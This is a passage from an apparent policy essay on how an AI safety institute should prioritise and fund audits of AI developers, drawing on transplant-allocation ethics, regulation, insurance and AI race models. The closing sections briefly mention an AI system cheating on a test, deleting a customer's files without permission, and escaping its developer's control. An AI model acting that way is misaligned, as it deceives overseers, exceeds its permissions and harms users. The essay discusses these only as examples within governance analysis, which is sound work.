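Survival was good, but the fear of relapse had some basis. In the trial by Louvet and colleagues, 34% of the patients who hadn't waited drank again, compared with 25% of those who had. Healio's *High alcohol intake more frequent after early LT in alcohol-related hepatitis* (2022) reported that heavy drinking was also more common after early transplants. Schroeder and colleagues found a larger gap, with 21% of the cirrhosis patients drinking again within three years.

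Relapse can also kill. Ferrarese and colleagues report that in the American group, five-year survival was 95% for patients who stayed sober and between 53% and 62% for those who started drinking again early. Predicted five-year survival was 77% for patients who kept drinking harmfully, but 94% for those who drank harmfully and then stopped for good, about the same as for those who never drank harmfully.

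Doctors had a medical reason to care about future drinking, but six months of sobriety was a crude way to predict it. *Recent advances in alcoholic hepatitis* cites a systematic review of 22 studies, which found that time sober before a transplant poorly predicted relapse. Colmenero and colleagues link longer sobriety to a lower risk, but say it is nearly impossible to predict which patients will stay sober. Many centres have replaced the fixed rule with specialist assessments. *Alcohol Relapse and Adverse Outcomes in Early Versus Routine Liver Transplant* (Hemy, Fetz and Jayakumar, 2024) reports that British Columbia did so for selected patients in 2019. Germany still generally requires six months for cirrhosis, with exceptions for some acute cases.

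The early recipients weren't typical drinkers. According to MDedge, Mathurin's trial required a first episode of liver failure, close family support, no severe psychiatric disorder and a promise never to drink again. Many of these patients may therefore never have had the kind of warning that Savulescu's proposal requires. Colmenero and colleagues also report that 78% of 31 hepatitis patients whose livers had failed before were alive two years after the transplant. This group is small and probably also carefully chosen, but even patients with an earlier warning did far better than Mathurin's patients without a transplant, of whom 23% survived six months.

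Moss and Siegler could accept all these figures, because they argued mainly from fairness. But anyone who wants drinkers to wait longer now has to defend that on grounds of fairness, and admit that some people who would have done well with a new liver will die waiting.

### From patients to companies

These writers had patients in mind, and some of their objections are much weaker when the claimant is an AI developer. The objection about harshness largely disappears, because a company that gets no evaluator time may lose money or even close, but it can't be left to die as an injured person can. The people who could suffer badly are members of the public, who are more like the occupants of the other car in Anderson's example. They didn't make the developer's choices, so even Davies and Savulescu's rule gives no reason to weaken their claim to protection. An institute that adapted the rule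 could let past conduct affect priority when little harm is at stake, and ignore it when giving the developer lower priority would put the public in serious danger.

The objection about disrespect also mostly doesn't apply to companies, because a company has no feelings to hurt and can't have had a deprived childhood. The objection about consistency still applies. A rule that penalised small developers for releasing open-weight models but not large ones for cutting short their private testing would be as arbitrary as one that penalised smoking but not skiing. Doubts about free will apply less directly, and whether a company can be responsible for anything is a separate question.

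The problem of evidence remains. Companies keep more records than patients do, but they also control who sees them. Savulescu's proposal may help. An institute could offer a developer free testing before release, with protection for its trade secrets and enough time to fix what the testers find. The institute would know if the developer refused. It would be much harder to judge a developer that accepted but failed to fix a flaw, since outsiders may not know whether a fix was possible.

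Allocators who rank by expected benefit should take the six-month rule as a warning. If they disapprove of a developer, they should check their estimate of how likely it is to act on findings against its response to earlier findings.

Hansson's worry about trust may apply more strongly to companies than to patients, because a developer that hides a flaw endangers other people, while a patient who lies to a doctor mostly endangers himself. If admitting a weakness could lower a developer's priority, the developer would have a reason to run fewer tests or hide the results. An institute that still wanted to count responsibility could limit the damage by penalising developers for refusing help but never for what they disclose.

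## The case for examining the riskiest developers first, at their own expense

On the fourth position, evaluators and auditors should go first to the developers that put other people at the greatest risk, and those developers should pay for the work. A developer may not welcome a high priority as a patient on a waiting list would, because it brings in outsiders who test its models, read its internal documents and may delay its next release. An institute that punishes a reckless developer with a low priority may therefore be doing it a favour, while leaving the public exposed.

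### Two decisions

When doctors decide whom to treat first, they usually also decide who suffers from the shortage. If James gets the liver, Jack goes without, and he can't pay money instead. An AI safety institute can send evaluators wherever the public is in most danger and decide separately who pays for their time.

Roemer's proposal to charge smokers for part of their treatment also used the bill to hold them responsible, and the Norwegian doctors liked that idea least. A bill can keep a poor patient away from the doctor. This matters less for a large AI developer, which can afford to pay, and an institute with the legal power could examine the developer before collecting the money.

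Charging for review also weakens the complaint from A, the careful developer, that it got no review while careless B got two months. If review is a burden that developers pay for, being left alone is closer to a reward. A still loses the chance to reassure its customers with a good result, so the institute could sell it a review whenever auditors are free.

Suppose the institute charges £1 million a month. B pays £2 million, C pays £1 million and A pays nothing. If B then took precautions that cut its risk from 5% to 1%, the institute would spend two months on C and could spend the remaining month on any of the three developers. The reviewers would prevent only 7 units of harm instead of 11.5, but the remaining harm would fall from 68.5 units to 33 because B had removed most of its own risk. An allocator that counts only the harm its reviewers prevent would miss this reduction.

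A £2 million fee probably wouldn't change B's behaviour, though. It is small next to the £40 million in sales that a developer lost in the earlier example by delaying a model for three months. Most of B's incentive to change would have to come from the threat of having to fix the flaws before release.

It's less clear why it should matter whether a developer took the risk knowingly, since the public is in the same danger either way. A developer that ignored a warning may be less likely to fix the problem unprompted, which is a reason to visit it sooner, but that reason rests on its likely behaviour rather than on blame. It is easier to justify using blame to decide how much a developer pays. Britain's Health and Safety Executive charges companies for its inspectors' time only if they find a material breach of the law. An AI institute could charge every developer for a basic review, and charge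 extra for return visits to those that ignored the first one.

### Choosing whom to inspect

Regulators of factories, farms and banks have more sites than inspectors. Under *risk-based regulation*, they score each site by how likely a failure is and how much damage it would do, and visit the highest-scoring sites most often. Philip Hampton recommended this approach for British inspectors in a 2005 review for the Treasury. He wanted the scores to reflect past performance and future risk, and regulators to keep a small element of random inspection.

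Without random visits, a developer with a low risk score would know that it would not be visited, and every developer would have a reason to hide whatever might raise its score. An AI institute can reduce this hiding by scoring facts that are hard to conceal, such as what a released model can do, how many people use it and whether its weights are open. A study of American workplace inspections suggests that better targeting could prevent many more injuries, so good scores are worth some effort.

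However, the three-developer example showed that sending every reviewer to the riskiest developer doesn't prevent the most harm. A sensible version of the fourth position would choose which developers must accept review based on their risk, then use marginal benefit to decide how long reviewers spend with each one.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that enforcement should also depend on how the company responds. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, regulators use persuasion. If that fails, they send a warning letter, then seek civil penalties, then criminal ones, and finally suspend or revoke the company's licence. They escalate only as far as the company's conduct requires and ease off when it cooperates. Most cases should end near the base, partly because companies know about the penalties at the top. A regulator that has only the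 most drastic penalty will rarely dare to use it, so companies are unlikely to take its threats seriously.

This resembles Savulescu's golden opportunity, since both are ways of judging people by how they respond to a fair offer. But a patient who refuses the offer loses priority, while a developer that refuses gets more attention. For AI, the lower steps might be a request for documents and a short review, and the upper steps a full audit, an order to fix any problems found, and a ban on release. An institute that relies on voluntary agreements can use only the lower steps.

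### Making the polluter pay

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted the *polluter-pays principle* in 1972. In its original form, polluters pay for the prevention and control measures that governments require, so that a product's price includes the cost of making it cleanly. This isn't a punishment, since even a careful factory pays for its filters. For an AI developer, the equivalent costs are those of evaluations, audits and repairs.

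The simplest way for governments to charge developers is a fee for each review, which rises with the amount of attention a developer needs. A small company like C might be unable to pay, and if the fee goes straight to the auditor, the auditor has a reason to please the developer.

A *levy* charges the whole industry and puts the money in a common pool. A levy of 0.1% on $100 billion of data-centre spending would raise $100 million, more than the combined annual funding of the UK institute and the US centre. But a flat levy charges careless and careful companies of the same size the same amount, so it funds inspections without giving companies an incentive to be safer.

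Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. In principle this gives it every reason to prevent the harm, but a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a developer worth £5 billion has a 1% chance of causing £100 billion of damage. The expected harm is £1 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only £50 million, a twentieth of that. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*. Compulsory insurance is meant to close part of this gap. The developer pays a premium every year, before anything has gone wrong, and the insurer loses money if something does.

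### What insurers could do

Insurance also makes customers less careful because the insurer will pay for their losses, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers do enough to outweigh this effect. Insurers can inspect their customers, charge risky ones more, make them pay part of each loss, or refuse to cover anyone who skips basic precautions.

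The evidence on whether insurance reduces harm is mixed. Trout cites an American study in which drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them were safer than average to begin with and then became 30% safer. Insurance sometimes seems to increase the harm from frequent, minor pollution, but it seems to reduce the harm from rare disasters such as oil spills. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects the nuclear plants it covers and sets premiums partly by what the inspectors find. By contrast, Trout expects the worst moral hazard from national compensation funds like the American oil spill fund, whose main income is a fixed tax on each barrel.

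Trout then compares two laws that would require AI companies to insure themselves.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers, and companies that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide variety, many of them small and frequent | Specific catastrophes that insurers usually exclude |
| Cover required | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
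| Insuring through the company's own subsidiary | Allowed | Banned |
| Expected effect | Little or no reduction in harm | Much larger reduction in harm |

Under the broad mandate, insurers would spread their attention over many small policies and learn about the risks only as claims came in. The largest developers would use *pure captives*, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, so the parent would still bear the risk. Under the narrow mandate, an insurer could lose $2 billion on a single event, so it would have to study the danger in advance.

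Such an insurer would be hard to find. After talking to people in the industry, Trout estimates that a few companies might offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, for a premium of 6–10% of the maximum payout, or $18–30 million for a $300 million policy. Probably no one would sell cover much above $500 million. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide joint cover if they didn't. Members of a mutual pay for each other's disasters, so they have a reason to insist on precautions, while a hired auditor may not. But they are also rivals, and may not want to show each other their models.

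Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the idea, though it didn't fund the research. Trout acknowledges that an insurer loses money only when its customers are held legally liable for harm, so it can save money by helping them bury evidence. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the damage it causes even if it was careful. Trout also acknowledges that insurers lack expertise in AI and might have to set premiums by rough measures such as company size. A and B would then pay the same if they were equally large, which could still discourage both from expanding too fast but wouldn't reward A's precautions.

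### The White House Accord

The US government has taken a much lighter approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of controls that each company should set up:

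1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
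4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the problems get fixed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal weight, as Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. In Ayres and Braithwaite's terms, it is only the base of the pyramid, although the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might later make sense. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* judged that the commitments went little further than those the leading developers had already made.

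The accord originally had no dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting. Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

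Judged against the fourth position, the accord gets the bill roughly right and leaves out the order. Each company hires its own auditor, all six have the same deadline, and no public body decides which one most needs examining. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing. Developers that didn't sign, including Z.ai and DeepSeek, have made no such promise at all. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency and not to the companies' leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*

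### How deep an audit goes

A company could satisfy the accord with a thorough audit or a shallow one. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how thorough an audit is. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the company. At AAL-4, they would be able to rule out serious deception by the company.

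Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2, in the near term, for the companies closest to the state of the art. This is a form of risk-based regulation, but it ranks developers by how advanced they are rather than how carelessly they behave. An institute could combine the two criteria by also requiring the deeper AAL-2 audit of any developer that had ignored an earlier warning.

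OpenAI's recent agreements with outside assessors show how far a developer can limit an audit. In November 2026 it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams and choose which staff they talk to. Apollo's staff will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information to protect its security or intellectual property. METR will do a narrower assessment than it had proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer, but it took several of these details from the announcements. Assessors would find it hard to reach AAL-2 on these terms.

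### When the audited company hires the auditor

The main weakness of making developers pay is that an auditor who depends on a company's money has a reason to go easy on it. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares AI auditors to the agencies that rated bundles of home loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies for their ratings, and a bank that didn't get the top rating could take its business to a more lenient competitor. Government certification of the agencies didn't solve this problem.

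The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to get a yearly pollution audit from a private firm that they chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly moved 233 of 473 plants to a new system, in which they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other staff repeated the measurements at some of the plants (*back-checks*). In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

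Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as complying when it wasn't. Plants audited under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

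Duflo and her colleagues made all their changes at once, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. The package would still be a good model for AI. Developers would pay a levy into a pool, a public body would choose the auditor, and a second team would repeat some of the tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest related safeguards, including standard terms of engagement, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a body that audits the auditors.

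California has adopted some rules of this kind. From 2029, AI auditors will have to register with the state, and they may not take on audits where a financial interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The governor has since ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. Audits are voluntary but can reduce a developer's legal liability, so a risky developer has a reason to look for a lenient auditor. Assigning auditors at random would prevent this.

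AI lacks two things that helped in Gujarat. The first is a legal limit on a quantity that a second team can remeasure. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that an evaluator's results may not mean much outside the settings tested. So if two teams disagree about a model, it may not be clear that either was dishonest. The second is a regulator that can punish the worst offenders. A plant manager in Gujarat had reason to fear an honest report, whereas a signatory of the accord risks little more than embarrassment, and only if somebody publishes the findings.

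### Why paying doesn't end the queue

A developer that pays for its own audit saves public money but still takes up an auditor's time. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) described the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have turned to as a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most of the people who could join these groups already work for developers, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Hiring from developers adds auditors quickly but may take people away from the developers' own safety teams.

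If there are three qualified teams, each audit takes four months, as long as Apollo's stay at OpenAI, and six developers want an audit in January, three of them have to wait until May. Offering the teams twice as much money changes who waits, and the highest bidder may be the richest developer rather than the riskiest. This is another argument for a central pool, since a public body that pays the auditors can also decide where they go first. Back-checks make the queue a little longer, since ten audits take as much time as twelve if a second team fully repeats one in five.

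Money should increase the supply of some auditors faster than others. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the systems around it (access controls, monitoring, protection against theft), and of how the company makes decisions. Audits of the model need scarce AI safety specialists and go out of date fastest. Ordinary IT and security auditors already have many of the skills needed to audit the surrounding systems, and audits of decision-making can follow established methods. An institute with a levy to spend could therefore hire conventional auditors fairly quickly for most of the work at every large developer, and save its few specialists for the models that seem most dangerous.

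## Whether the risk AI developers take is self-imposed

Philosophers developed the responsibility argument for patients like Jack, whose drinking damaged his own liver. A developer that skips its safety tests mostly endangers other people, and this is the main weakness in comparing it with Jack. The comparison is also weaker because the developer may be under pressure from rivals, and because a company can replace everyone who made the decision.

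### Who bears the harm

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes scams, blackmail and cyberattacks, and the victims often have no dealings with the developer whose model the criminal used. Systemic risks, such as people losing their jobs to AI, also fall mainly on outsiders. Some malfunctions harm the user, as when someone follows a chatbot's wrong advice, but a powerful system that escaped its developer's control could harm anyone.

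Users are harder to classify because they have agreed to some of the risk. Suppose a programmer reads a warning and still lets an AI agent delete files without asking. If the agent deletes the programmer's own project, the programmer imposed that risk on themselves, and the developer lost nothing. The programmer has less to complain about after consenting, but consent covers only the person who gave it. A clinic that installs an AI tool has consented to the risk, but its patients may not know that the tool exists.

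The developer's own losses include failed training runs, stolen models, lawsuits, fines and customers who leave. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the developer's staff too, but a staff of 8,000 would be only one in a million of the world's 8 billion people.

Experts see a similar gap between the people exposed to AI risks and the companies that should address those risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24. For each risk, they scored seven groups from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable the group was and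 how responsible it was for addressing the risk.

For nearly all the risks, the affected public had a median vulnerability score of 4 or 5, but its responsibility score was mostly 2 or 3. Developers of general-purpose AI typically scored 3 or 4 for vulnerability and 4 or 5 for responsibility. They were vulnerable to lawsuits, damaged reputations and action by regulators, whereas users and the public would suffer the direct harm. Companies that supply computing power and data mostly scored only 2 for vulnerability.

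These scores don't show that developers deserve less help. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability and causal influence, which is closer to Hansson's task responsibility than to blame, so a developer could score 5 without having done anything wrong. The scores for developers' vulnerability are also less certain than those for the public. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Many of the experts specialise in the risks they rated, so they may be more worried than other people, though this probably affects their estimates of how bad the harm would be more than their view of who would suffer it.

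### What the public loses when an institute penalises B

In the three-developer example, an institute that discounts or excludes the careless developer, B, prevents less harm overall than one that ranks by expected benefit alone. To see who bears that loss, suppose each developer bears a tenth of the harm from its own systems and the public bears the rest. The last two columns compare each rule with ranking by expected benefit alone.

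| Weight given to B | Order of months | Harm prevented | Extra harm to B | Net extra harm to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | B, C, B | 11.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | C, B, C | 11 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| None | C, C, then A or C | 7 | 0.75 | 4.05 |

Any discount between 20% and 80% moves one month from B to C, where it does almost as much good, so the exact size of a moderate penalty hardly matters here. Excluding B is much worse, because the public then loses more than five times as much as B, the company the institute wanted to penalise. If the danger is a pandemic or a wave of cyberattacks, the developer's own share is probably less than a tenth, and the public would bear even more of the loss.

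An institute could instead take the idea of self-imposed risk literally and discount only the harm that B would suffer, which is a tenth of the total. Even if it ignored that tenth, B's two months would prevent 4.5 and 2.25 units of harm to the public. C's first two months are worth 4 and 2, so the order would stay B, C, B. The order would change only if B bore more than a fifth of the harm.

It matters who suffers the harm, even if the argument for responsibility criteria is about fairness between claimants, as its supporters could reply. In Le Grand's case of the drunk driver, treating the pedestrian first makes the driver wait and helps the driver's victim, whereas sending evaluators away from B penalises B and puts its potential victims in more danger.

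### Whether rivals leave a developer any choice

A developer may also say that it had no real alternative, because a less careful rival would have taken its place if it had slowed down. The Delphi experts put the chance that an AI race causes a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6% on average, or 7% if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

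*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. The 338 participants, recruited online, played in pairs. Each person played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the player who got furthest won 100 units.

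The winner could still lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had played Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

Neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance was supported. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their separately measured attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the rival's last move was the most robust predictor. In a level race, a player who had just played Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just played Unsafe.

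The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step that a player was behind was associated with about a third higher odds of playing Unsafe. But this was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses, and only just (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). By contrast, the estimates for a player who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival show slightly more Unsafe play when ahead. The researchers warn against reading any of these patterns as cause and effect.

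The players also risked only their own earnings, so the experiment is about self-imposed risk. A developer that mostly endangers other people has less reason to hold back than the players did. In the researchers' simulations, when the maximum private risk was 90%, the most successful strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the rival. When it was 10%, the most successful strategy was to always play Unsafe.

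If the rival's last move does affect what players choose, that supports a partial excuse for developers that cut safety tests after others do. The excuse is weaker for a developer that cuts them first. In the experiment, players who chose Unsafe in the opening round, before their rival had done anything, were also more likely to choose it later.

### Races that nobody wants to win

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers stronger support for the excuse of competitive pressure. In its theoretical model, several firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each devotes a larger share to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though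 the expected value of achieving AGI is negative for them.

In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, Dziuda explains this by noting that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether it takes part or not. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a firm 100 units. Its probability is 9% if the firm stays out and 10% if it becomes the fourth firm in the race. Without a catastrophe, each of the four firms has an equal chance of winning a prize worth 20. Racing is worth

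$$(0.9 \times 0.25 \times 20) - (0.1 \times 100) = -5.5,$$

while staying out is worth $-0.09 \times 100 = -9$. The firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would be worth 0 to it, but since its rivals are racing it does better by joining them.

This firm adds only one percentage point to the risk and might accept blame for only that point. If the other three firms say the same, the four firms together account for four of the ten points, and nobody answers for the other six. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) discusses a similar problem with votes. If a motion passes by a wide margin, no single voter changed the result, so nobody would be responsible if responsibility depended only on the difference each person made. One alternative is to ask whether someone's action was a necessary part of some set of actions that was enough to produce the result. By that test, a firm can't escape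 responsibility by pointing out that the others would have raced anyway.

Economists disagree about whether more competitors make the race more dangerous. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that the danger can be greatest with two. In his model, players choose how far to restrain a technology. Less restraint makes it more powerful but raises the risk of a catastrophe that harms them all. With $N$ equally matched players, the advantage of being slightly less careful than the others is proportional to $(N-1)/N^2$, which is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.09 for ten. It shrinks because a small edge is less likely to decide the winner when there are many players. In his later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, extra firms increase the danger because they shift more of the industry's limited resources from safety to speed.

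In Polborn's earlier model, the risk depends only on the least careful player, so a company that is more careful than the rest gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, every player therefore chooses the same level of restraint, and the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels are possible. The other players can use the excuse that holding back alone would have achieved nothing, but the most reckless player can't, because it sets the limit for everyone.

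Racing isn't inevitable in every model either. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms face risk only if they develop AI faster than safety knowledge advances, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that such firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make firms release AI too early, but that some firms wait to learn from their rivals' experiments.

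### How much of the racing is pressure

Gan's model separates competition for a commercial prize from a developer's failure to count the danger it creates for others. A developer might cite the competition as an excuse, but could hardly cite that failure. With three developers, each counts only a third of the extra danger that its speed creates. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. A common rule that best served their joint interests would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%.

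The contest explains about 65% of that difference in risk, or 44% in a version where racing carries a 25% risk. These figures average over the order in which Gan removes the two causes. Competition might therefore account for roughly half of the extra risk. But Gan assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that choice. The result shows how strong competition would have to be to explain the choice, but can't confirm that it is that strong. Developers could also want to win the prize and still be able to refuse it. Even the slower pace is too fast by the public's standards, because the model counts only the developers' own losses.

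How much a developer could achieve by slowing down alone is uncertain. UChicago Harris reports that, in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, a developer that credibly commits to caution can lead its rivals to slow down too, which may leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, so one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone.

But some precautions put a developer at little competitive disadvantage. It can accept free outside testing, tell rivals about flaws they may share, and support rules that would bind all developers equally. Bueno de Mesquita notes that developers may want such rules for selfish reasons, because common limits relieve the pressure to cut corners. A developer that blames competition for its choices while lobbying against an industry-wide limit has helped create that pressure. An institute that wanted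 to consider a developer's responsibility could ask whether it refused precautions that its rivals couldn't have exploited, rather than how fast it moves.

### Whether a company can be to blame

List holds that an entity is fit to be held responsible if it can make moral judgements and act on them, has the information it needs, and has control over its choice. He thinks a well-organised company can meet all three conditions. It can have procedures for deciding what is right and gather information at least as well as a person can, and its board may have considered a safer course and rejected it. A crowd that causes a stampede can't be responsible in this way, because nobody organised it to make decisions.

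Holding only individuals responsible can leave nobody accountable for a disaster. Almost 200 people died when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran the ferry, but no individual was legally responsible to an extent that matched the harm.

A company can do something that everyone involved in the decision opposes. List's example is a court with three judges, but the same could happen in a developer's release committee. Suppose the developer allows a release only if the tests are complete, the safeguards work and the model is secure against theft. Each of the three committee members thinks a different condition is unmet. If they vote on each condition separately, every condition passes by two votes to one, and the company releases a model that every member wanted to hold back. *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*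 treats decisions like this as strong evidence that a group can be an agent in its own right.

*The Moral Agency of Group Agents* raises the concern that moral responsibility depends on emotions such as guilt and indignation. A company's staff can feel guilty, but it is less clear that the company can. This is a reasonable objection to condemning companies as we condemn people. It matters less for a waiting list or a bill, which can work if the company can change its decisions in response.

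Individual staff can still share the blame. List mentions people who carry out a decision, people who authorise it, and people who design the organisation that makes the decision. A safety researcher who argued for more tests and lost may have done none of these. But if the institute gives the company low priority, that researcher's team loses help, and the executives who overruled the researcher may welcome having fewer evaluators.

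### When the leadership has changed

It is harder to know how long a company should stay responsible. Diamantis (2019) asks in *Corporate Essence and Identity in Criminal Law* how a court can tell whether it is punishing the same corporation that committed the crime. This seems easy if the punishment comes soon and the company has hardly changed. But companies merge, sell divisions and replace their managers, and AI developers can do all of this between one model and the next.

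Suppose a developer releases a model in March despite a warning and earns £40 million from it. By December it has a new chief executive, a new board and a safety team that can stop a release. An institute that ranks by expected benefit should now give little weight to the March release, because different people are making decisions under different rules. For the same reason, it would be odd to blame the new leadership. But the company may still have the £40 million, so the institute can fairly charge it for a review of the March model.

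*Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) defends a similar distinction for people. It argues that even someone who is no longer the same agent as before can still be complicit in what they did, open to criticism for it, or liable for it. For a company, liability could pass to a new owner along with the money, while criticism stays with the managers who made the decision.

A company also shouldn't be able to clear its record by changing its name. Whatever the company calls itself, an institute can check who approves releases, what evidence they must see, and whether anyone can overrule them.

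List suggests dealing with this before anything goes wrong, by licensing powerful organisations in high-stakes fields only if they have procedures that make them fit to be held responsible. Without such procedures, the ferry company would never have been allowed to run ferries. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from releasing powerful models until it could show who decides on a release and how they weigh the dangers.

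### Whether an AI system can have taken the risk

An institute that ranks individual systems might hold a system's own behaviour against it, such as cheating on a test or deleting a customer's files without permission. List sees no reason in principle why a sophisticated future robot couldn't meet his three conditions. But pursuing goals isn't enough to make a system blameworthy. Nobody blames a thermostat, though it is a simple agent by his definition because it registers the temperature and acts to change it.

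Even a system that understood right and wrong would not have chosen its training. People don't choose their upbringing either, and most of us still hold adults responsible for what they do. The difference is that a developer designs the training, decides when to stop it and chooses whether to release the result. If the system needs more safety work because the developer rushed, it had no part in the decision to rush.

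Blame is even harder to assign because a developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once. If one copy deletes a customer's files, evaluators have good reason to examine the model, since the other copies might well have done the same in its place. But those copies didn't delete anything. A later version may share much of its training with the earlier one yet behave quite differently. The argument in *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* could be extended to versions of a model, but a later version that took no part in a decision is hard to call complicit, and it has no money to pay for the damage.

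So far the AI system has only been something to examine, but it would have its own claim to safety resources if it had welfare, meaning that things could go well or badly for it. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about this possibility in their Delphi study, but the answers can't settle how serious it is, because none of the study's categories of harm covered harm to AI systems and the experts understood the question in different ways. The researchers therefore left the results out of their main charts and warned against reading the low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

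If some systems do have welfare, research into what harms them would help the systems themselves. Refusing that help because their developer was reckless would be like refusing a child a transplant because its parents drank. The institute would be making the same mistake as when it excludes B, penalising someone who didn't make the choice.

### The losses a developer bears itself

The responsibility argument still applies where a developer knowingly risked its own money and now wants public help to recover it. Suppose two developers ask a government emergency team to rebuild their computer systems after a cyberattack. Each will lose £50 million if it has to wait, and nobody outside either company will suffer. One kept backups, but the attackers destroyed them. The other ignored two warnings to make any. The team can reasonably help the first developer first, because the second's loss is bad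 option luck (the result of a risk it chose to take) and falls on nobody else.

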